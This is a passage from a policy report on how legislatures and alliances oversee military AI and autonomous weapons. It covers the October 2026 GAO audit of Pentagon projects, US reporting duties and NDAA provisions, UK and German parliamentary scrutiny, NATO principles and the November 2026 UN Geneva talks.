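GAO published its audit of responsible AI on 14 October 2026, at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee. It surveyed ten parts of the department, each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with intelligence, maps and weapons of mass destruction. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

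| Subject | What the ten officials answered |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some; four had not |
| Requirements and the tenets | Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance, or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
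| Sharing tools and good practice | Six said it would help them follow the tenets |

The four offices that had found no risks are arguably more worrying than the six projects with known risks, since finding risks is the purpose of such checks. Any software that recognises targets will fail in some conditions, and an office that has not found those conditions cannot warn troops about them. Czyz said some of the projects were still at an early stage, which may partly explain why the four offices had found none.

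News reports differ on how far the requirements of four projects departed from the tenets. KJZZ reported that the requirements were not aligned with the tenets, while EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) made the stronger claim that none of them matched. A research project may not have formal requirements yet, but changing requirements to reflect the tenets usually costs more once a contract is signed.

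An official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system may not be responsible for monitoring it. But someone answering on a project's behalf should be able to find out, and the people who later operate the system will have a harder time asking.

The audit also examined the department's Responsible AI Working Council, through which the services and agencies share solutions. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that working together could have eased. Air Force officials, for instance, were setting up their own oversight and had trouble finding out what others were doing.

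The Responsible AI Division, which organises the council, had permission in 2023 to fill ten posts, one of them for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had three staff to support 378 reported AI uses. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised.

GAO recommended that the chief digital and AI officer issue a charter for the council, setting out members' duties and how often they meet, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. The charter should be easy to write, but it is unclear how the department will meet the staffing recommendation if its officials do not expect to hire anyone.

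GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out two older recommendations. One was to count and plan for its AI workforce. The other came from GAO (2022), an audit that found the department had not clearly defined which organisations were responsible for what in AI. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, made the same complaint at a 2025 hearing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

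### What a survey of ten can show

Ten projects are less than 3 per cent of the 378 that the department had reported, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO did not pick the ten at random, and each organisation answered about one project, so the Army counts no more than a small agency. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of such answers anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. GAO warned that the results cannot be generalised, and they do not show that 30 per cent of the Pentagon's AI projects lack plans for monitoring.

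The survey does show that these gaps exist in more than one organisation. If officials on only 5 per cent of projects were unsure about monitoring, a random sample of ten projects would include three or more such cases only about 1 per cent of the time. The sample was not random, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the three found were not rare exceptions.

The answers are also old, because officials gave them between 12 June and 14 August 2025, when the council was not meeting and five months before Hegseth told the forces in his January strategy to move faster. GAO published them 14 months after the survey closed, although it updated its project descriptions until March 2026. If GAO asked the same ten projects the same questions again, Congress could see whether the strategy had made monitoring more or less common.

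The survey did not cover some of what Congress most needs to know. Officials reported their own plans, so the results do not show whether the monitoring promised in seven cases works. The published results also do not show how many of the projects, if any, count as autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

American law obliges the Pentagon to give Congress three kinds of information about autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service:

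| Defence act for fiscal year | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (section 251) | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with a description and reasons | Within 30 days |
| 2025 (section 1066) | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 |
| 2026 (section 1061) | Any waiver issued under the directive | When it happens |

These duties give the defence committees much more information than the public gets. President Trump ordered an update of the directive by 3 September 2026. If the department met that deadline, the committees should have received the new text's main points and the reasons for them by 3 October. If they heard nothing, the update is probably late. They should also know whether any weapon has passed senior review, which the Pentagon will not tell reporters.

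Members of Congress who are notified of a waiver can ask why the need was urgent and whether it still is. The directive does not require anyone in the department to ask either question.

None of the three duties covers a decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review. A yearly count of exemptions, with the reason for each, would help the committees find weapons that a service had wrongly classified as semi-autonomous. The duties also leave out software that only recommends targets. The law requires notice of a change to the directive only after the change is made, so Congress can object but cannot stop it in advance without passing a law.

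Oversight depends heavily on the quality of the reports. In June Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described loading papers into an AI tool to draft a yearly report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. This seems harmless for routine reports. But a report on autonomous weapons is useful mainly for revealing doubts and disagreements, which a summary of finished documents is likely to miss.

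Congress's strongest power is over money, and the administration's budget request would weaken it. The request puts $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomous systems in a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House Appropriations Committee called this approach "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reported, because such a bill has its own timetable and goes through different committees. Senate rules also generally keep policy conditions out of reconciliation bills, so members could much more easily forbid spending on a particular kind of weapon in the annual bill.

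### The defence bills for fiscal 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved its defence policy bill in early June after arguments about the Iran war and Pentagon purchasing, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee finished its own, more detailed version on 10 June.

The Senate text would make the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and try to give it some content. According to the Arms Control Association, autonomous weapons and military AI would have to:

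- let human operators supervise them;
- include ways to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- give the people in charge enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The Senate text is stricter than the directive. Read literally, it might forbid Horowitz's air-to-air missile, which nobody can call back after launch. It might also forbid the hunting munition from the earlier examples wherever jamming cuts its radio link, unless a commander's preset limits count as supervision. The lawmakers may not intend either result, since the same bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. If Congress enacts the text, Pentagon lawyers will need to know whether it intended the literal reading.

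The record-keeping rule could be more useful than the supervision rule, because it would help investigators find out why a weapon hit the wrong thing. But it would be hard to apply to loitering munitions, which often lose their radio link before they destroy themselves, and to neural networks, whose "logic" may be impossible to interpret.

The bill would also create a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they usually far outnumber accidents. If a supervisor stops an attack on a tractor, for example, a record of the incident can help others learn about a fault before it hurts anyone. The Senate committee would also write the directive's review process into law and make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against an adapting enemy. The administration had asked Congress to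 cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

Much of the text came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware. The committee's Republican majority agreed to include it in the draft, which suggests the parties can agree on making existing policy permanent. The committee also included a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out a proposal by Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, to ban AI in choosing nuclear targets.

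None of this was law in late November, when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators from the two chambers were working on a joint text. By early December it was still unclear which of the Senate's provisions would survive. Congress has passed a defence policy act every year for more than six decades, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described this bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and Iran. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) traces a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon.

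If the bills are not finished by 3 January 2027, they lapse and the new Congress has to start again. That might not hurt the autonomous weapons provisions, because Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig, and could put the text back into next year's bill. In September Reed, Coons and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wrote that recent events suggested agencies were putting the speed of AI adoption ahead of effective governance.

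### The House of Lords report and its answer

British law does not require the Ministry of Defence to tell Parliament when it approves an autonomous weapon or changes its policy on human involvement. Members learn about these decisions by asking questions and holding inquiries. A special House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems held the most thorough inquiry so far and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023.

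The committee concluded that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". It wanted the ministry to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, keep human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and rule out AI in nuclear command and control. It also wanted the ministry to give Parliament enough time and information to scrutinise policy before weapons entered service.

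The committee's proposed definition would have had the most effect on what ministers can say. It would call a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. This is close to the American definition. The hunting munition would count as fully autonomous under it, so ministers could not have developed one without breaking their promise.

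In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt a definition. It argued that it was already proceeding with caution, that existing law prohibits the irresponsible uses that worried the committee, and that an official definition could distract from the question of human responsibility. It promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever role AI plays in the systems around them.

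The argument about distraction has some merit, as the international disputes over definitions show. But a promise about "fully autonomous weapons" depends on a definition, and without a published one Parliament can't check whether the ministry has kept its promise. The Lords committee had little means of pressing the point because it was temporary and ceased to exist once it had reported. The House debated the report in April 2024, and the government changed after a general election that July.

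### Britain's AI ethics panel

The UK Ministry of Defence set up an AI ethics advisory panel in 2021, which advised on the principles in the ministry's 2022 policy. A senior civil servant chaired it, and its members came from universities, industry and campaigning organisations. They included Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns for legal limits on autonomous weapons. The panel cannot approve or reject anything, and its members do not necessarily endorse the policy.

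A panel like this can be useful because a critic may notice a problem before the ministry has spent money on it. The Lords committee wanted the panel to examine not only principles but also how the ministry applies them, including to autonomous weapons, and to publish its agendas and minutes. Outsiders could then see whether officials took the advice.

The ethics panel has reportedly not met since December 2025. In the year since, the ministry has published the Defence Investment Plan, promised new policy frameworks for AI, and continued work on a targeting web described in its own slides as "autonomous by default". An ethics panel might have had advice on decisions like these. The ministry may have taken advice in other ways, but outsiders cannot know.

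The Pentagon's council and the British panel stopped meeting for a similar reason. No law required either to meet, so nobody had to explain when they didn't. The American council resumed meeting, and auditors reported the gap to Congress. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) warned in October that secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards raise doubts about human control in Britain. Parliament could easily address part of this by requiring the ministry to report each year when the panel met, what it discussed and which advice officials rejected.

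Britain's National Audit Office has stronger rights to see documents than the panel, but by law it cannot question the merits of policy. Its auditors could report that a drone programme was late or wasted money, but not that the drone should never have been allowed to choose its own targets.

### The Bundestag's votes on weapons and missions

The German parliament, the Bundestag, must approve major weapons spending and armed missions abroad. Its budget committee recently used its vote on large contracts to limit the first purchases of strike drones. An earlier case shows that the same power can force a debate about how a weapon is used as well as its price.

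In 2018 the Bundestag approved a lease of Israeli Heron TP drones without weapons. The governing parties had agreed that arming them would need a separate decision, after a full debate on the law and ethics. In 2020 the defence ministry sent members a report on how it proposed to use armed drones. The Social Democrats, who were in the government, still withheld their support that December. Members approved missiles for the drones in April 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

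Supporters of armed drones complained that for nearly four years German soldiers abroad went without protection that other armies had. That was a real drawback, and an argument against giving every legislature a veto over every weapon. But the ministry had to explain its rules in public before it got the missiles, and the British Parliament cannot require that. The result also depended heavily on politics, since the invasion of Ukraine seems to have changed more minds than the ethical debate did.

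The Bundestag's control over military missions could also affect the use of autonomous weapons. A 2005 law requires the government's request for approval to state the mission's area, duration, maximum number of troops and the capabilities of the forces. Members could therefore ask whether those capabilities include weapons that choose their own targets, and vote against the mission if they objected. They cannot amend the request, but they can later withdraw their consent. In an emergency, the government may act before the vote.

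The Bundestag's votes on deployments are no use for controlling the loitering munitions that Germany is now buying. The government does not need a mandate to station troops on an ally's territory in peacetime, so its brigade in Lithuania can receive the munitions without one. Once a war had begun, members would be voting under great pressure. Members who want to limit what the munitions' software may do would do better to attach conditions to the next contract.

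### The case for secrecy

Ministries give good reasons for keeping some facts about these weapons secret. Test results, confidence thresholds and the limits on a search area would help an enemy. Governments also have to protect intelligence about the targets and the secrets of the companies that supply the software.

This is a strong argument for withholding information about how a weapon works, but a weaker one for withholding information about how officials control it. GAO's October audit is good evidence that the second kind can be published without the first. It covered target-recognition projects and organisations such as Cyber Command, and reported how many had oversight bodies and monitoring plans without revealing how to defeat any of them.

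Secrecy also hampers the Pentagon's own staff. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told GAO it had no responsible AI tools on its classified networks, so staff on the most sensitive projects may have the least help. The Air Force said it did not have enough information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. GAO's 2022 audit found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. Without a combined list, the department would have trouble noticing that several secret projects relied on the same faulty model.

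Members of Congress can get around some of this in classified briefings, but they cannot tell voters what they learned, and they need to know enough to ask the right question. A senator who asks whether any offensive autonomous weapon has passed senior review may get a truthful "no" while a service fields a similar weapon under an exemption.

Britain may soon have a closer model to copy in its oversight of nuclear spending. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee has long complained that Parliament cannot properly examine spending on nuclear programmes because the information is too sensitive to publish. In *Drift at the MoD*, the committee says it now understands that the government will set up a mechanism for members to do so. If ministers can trust a few members with details of nuclear submarines, they could let the same members see the legal reviews, test results and control limits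 of an autonomous drone.

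## Rules shared between allies and the UN talks

A parliament can oversee only its own country's forces, but Western forces usually expect to fight alongside allies. Allies share targets, software and sometimes weapons, so how well one country's limits work may depend on another's. NATO and the United States have both published principles for military AI, but neither set is legally binding. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on an international instrument, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

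### Why allies need compatible rules

In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado. Each country had approved its own system, but neither approval covered how the two would interact. Autonomous weapons make this problem worse because their software has to recognise allied vehicles as well as the enemy's.

Allies can fight together under different rules. Britain has joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines and the United States has not, yet they have fought several wars together since. But each force needs to know its partners' limits before an operation starts. Otherwise, a commander may discover during a battle that one ally cannot use another's data, or that a neighbouring unit's munitions are searching a road where friendly trucks are about to drive.

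### A British drone and an American munition

Suppose a British drone spots an enemy tank five kilometres from a town, and the British send its position to a nearby American unit. The unit has the hunting munition from the earlier examples, which chooses its own targets inside a marked area. The British Army requires an operator to watch such a munition near towns and be able to call it off, but the American unit may use it with preset limits alone.

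The British commander decides whether to share the position, on the advice of a British lawyer. The commander may attach conditions, for example that someone must supervise the attack live, and may withhold the position if the Americans refuse those conditions. The American commander then decides whether to attack, under American rules of engagement and on the advice of an American lawyer. The Pentagon's senior review and the American weapons review cover the munition. Britain's supervision rule doesn't apply to the munition unless the Americans have accepted that rule as a condition.

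| Question | Britain, which owns the drone | United States, which owns the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | The commander who shares the target | The commander who launches the munition |
| What does the lawyer advise on? | Whether to share, and on what conditions | Whether and how to attack |
| Whose limits on the human role apply? | Britain's, but only as a condition of sharing | America's |
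| What is each state responsible for? | Its own data, and knowingly helping an unlawful attack | The attack |

Putting both units under one coalition commander would not remove the difference, because countries usually keep their own restrictions, known as national caveats. In coalition air campaigns, they have often posted a "red card" officer at headquarters who can refuse a mission for their own aircraft. They could give that officer the same power over data for autonomous weapons.

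The age of the data matters as much as the approvals, because the American commander can't set sensible limits without knowing when the British saw the tank. If the munition arrives at 10:12, 12 minutes after the sighting, a tank that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour could be up to six kilometres away. That puts it somewhere in a circle of about 113 square kilometres, which includes part of the town. If the munition arrives after four minutes, the circle is only about 13 square kilometres and well clear of the town.

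Suppose the munition destroys a tractor and kills the driver. The law of state responsibility applies to autonomous weapons as it does to others, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law. Not every mistake is unlawful, but if this attack was, the United States would be responsible for it. Britain could share responsibility if it had helped while knowing the circumstances that made the attack unlawful.

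The lack of live supervision would not by itself make Britain responsible, because it breached British policy, not international law. But British ministers might have to explain why British data had led to an attack that British troops would not have been allowed to make. If an American drone had instead found the tank for a British munition, a British operator would have had to watch the attack.

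### What NATO's principles require

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in 2024. The strategy contains six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Apart from lawfulness, they closely follow the Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020. The governability principle comes closest to a rule on the human role. It calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

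Defence ministers agreed the autonomy plan in October 2022 to help allies adopt autonomous systems together and in line with these principles. At the same time, they set up a Data and AI Review Board to turn the principles into practical standards.

NATO members made a political commitment to follow these principles, but under the strategy the principles do not replace national or international obligations, and NATO cannot punish a member that ignores them. The principles also set no minimum for the human role, so both the British and the American limits in the example would comply. They probably matter most for what NATO itself buys. Its military command acquired a version of Maven, the American targeting software, in 2025, and the alliance can write its principles into such contracts.

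Asked in Parliament how Britain works with other countries to regulate military AI, the Foreign Office answered only in general terms. It said Britain was working with NATO allies to "advance the Alliance's approach" and supporting discussions at the UN (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia. Its measures broadly resemble those in Directive 3000.09. Endorsing states should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, train staff to avoid automation bias, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to deactivate any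 that behave in unintended ways.

The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it is broader than the American directive. But by its own terms it is not legally binding, and it does not require a person to approve attacks. The final version also omits a provision from an early version that states should keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

The current US position on the declaration is not entirely clear. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded a different Biden-era policy, and its requirement that systems be reliable, tested and controllable fits the declaration fairly well. US diplomatic support has weakened, however. In February 2026 the United States declined to sign the closing statement of a summit in Spain on responsible military AI, which 35 of the 85 countries present signed, Reuters reported. Cuts to the Pentagon's testing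 office also make it harder for the department to carry out the testing the declaration calls for.

### Britain's agreements with Ukraine and the United States

Under the agreement of 24 August 2026, Britain receives battlefield data from Ukraine, which can in return draw on British research and Britain's large AI industry. The partnership with the United States, announced on 22 September, aims to use AI for defence, protect critical infrastructure and make it easier for the two countries' forces to work together.

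Cole and Wilkinson mention no safeguards in either agreement, and their call for mandatory testing suggests that the agreements do not already require it.

The Ukrainian data needs particular care because video from strike drones probably shows mostly what operators chose to attack, so it may include too few tractors and buses for training software. Britain should ask for footage of attacks that operators called off or that went wrong, as well as successful ones. The American partnership could usefully include sharing test results and operating limits.

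### Who wanted a treaty at Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade but have not adopted a protocol on them. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

A group of government experts spent three years on the elements of a possible instrument and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a UN transcript. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reported in August that more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel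 and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, according to The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*.

The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of the 21st. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a rule book. The conference chair suggested two years to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding agreement, while Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiating an instrument whose legal status would stay open, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

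Russia held up the first day by demanding that observers, including the European Union, speak only at the end of each session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

A clear majority supported the proposal for a binding protocol early in the week, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is useful because it follows the drafts almost hour by hour:

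| When | What the draft said |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal status left open |
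| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates heard that its team had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold says the Americans had also worked to weaken the text and got the open-ended process they wanted.

The group of experts now has until 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate".

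The experts' new mandate is a small advance. The previous one, quoted in a UN (2025) document, asked them only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, and they now have to write an instrument. But they still decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can stop them from recommending a binding protocol.

### How Britain's position moved

In its 2024 submission to the UN, the UK government called existing humanitarian law, together with the rules on how states develop, buy and use weapons, "the suitable framework". It also said that no state should develop weapons that work without context-appropriate human involvement. In September 2025, 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, declared the draft rules ready to negotiate. Britain did not join them. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticised this, pointing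 out that Britain had repeatedly called the convention its preferred forum.

By November 2026 Britain, France and Germany were jointly proposing negotiations. After the conference Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, told Parliament that Britain had joined the consensus. He said the talks would consider how existing law applies, whether states need to codify or develop it, and whether to recommend a binding protocol, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

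The joint proposal suggests that Britain has moved from thinking existing law suitable to being willing to negotiate over it. Joining the consensus is weaker evidence, since the United States and Russia did too. Britain still hasn't said it wants the result to be binding.

### Is existing law enough?

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Its rules protecting civilians, including the duty to take feasible precautions, apply whatever weapon a force uses, and it already prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons. Supporters of this view can also argue that a treaty would mostly restrain states that are already careful, and that its definitions might soon be out of date.

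The ICRC replies that the law doesn't deal specifically enough with weapons whose users may not know what they will hit, or when and where. It wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. ICRC (2026) also proposes limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A munition could then attack a tank but not a house that soldiers were using, because recognising the house as a target depends on knowing how people are using it. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also wants binding rules. His office warns that criminals and armed groups could get weapons that target people.

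Alexi Drew, speaking at an event that UNA-UK described, thought the gap was in how states interpret the law, not the law itself. That seems close to the truth. Suppose a commander wants the hunting munition to search for an hour over a road that soldiers share with farmers. The law requires feasible precautions, but two competent lawyers could disagree about whether an hour is too long. A treaty could at least require a time limit and a way to stop the weapon, which would give armies that fight together the same minimum rules.

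The argument that Russia would ignore a treaty is a strong reason to doubt that one would protect Ukrainian civilians soon. It is a weaker argument against a treaty among allies, who would still gain a common rule. Opponents who say the law already forbids uncontrollable weapons have little reason to object to writing that into a treaty, although they may fear that negotiators would add new limits.

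### A treaty without the major military powers

Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty must now pursue one outside the convention. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions that way, without the consent of the largest military powers, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

A treaty on autonomous weapons like the one on cluster munitions could divide NATO, since Belgium might join and the United States almost certainly would not. The cluster munitions treaty allows its members to fight alongside countries that still use the weapons, but forbids them to expressly request cluster munitions when the choice of munition is theirs alone. Under a similar rule, if Britain joined, a British drone crew could still pass targets to an American unit, but might not be allowed to expressly request a munition that searches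 for its own targets.
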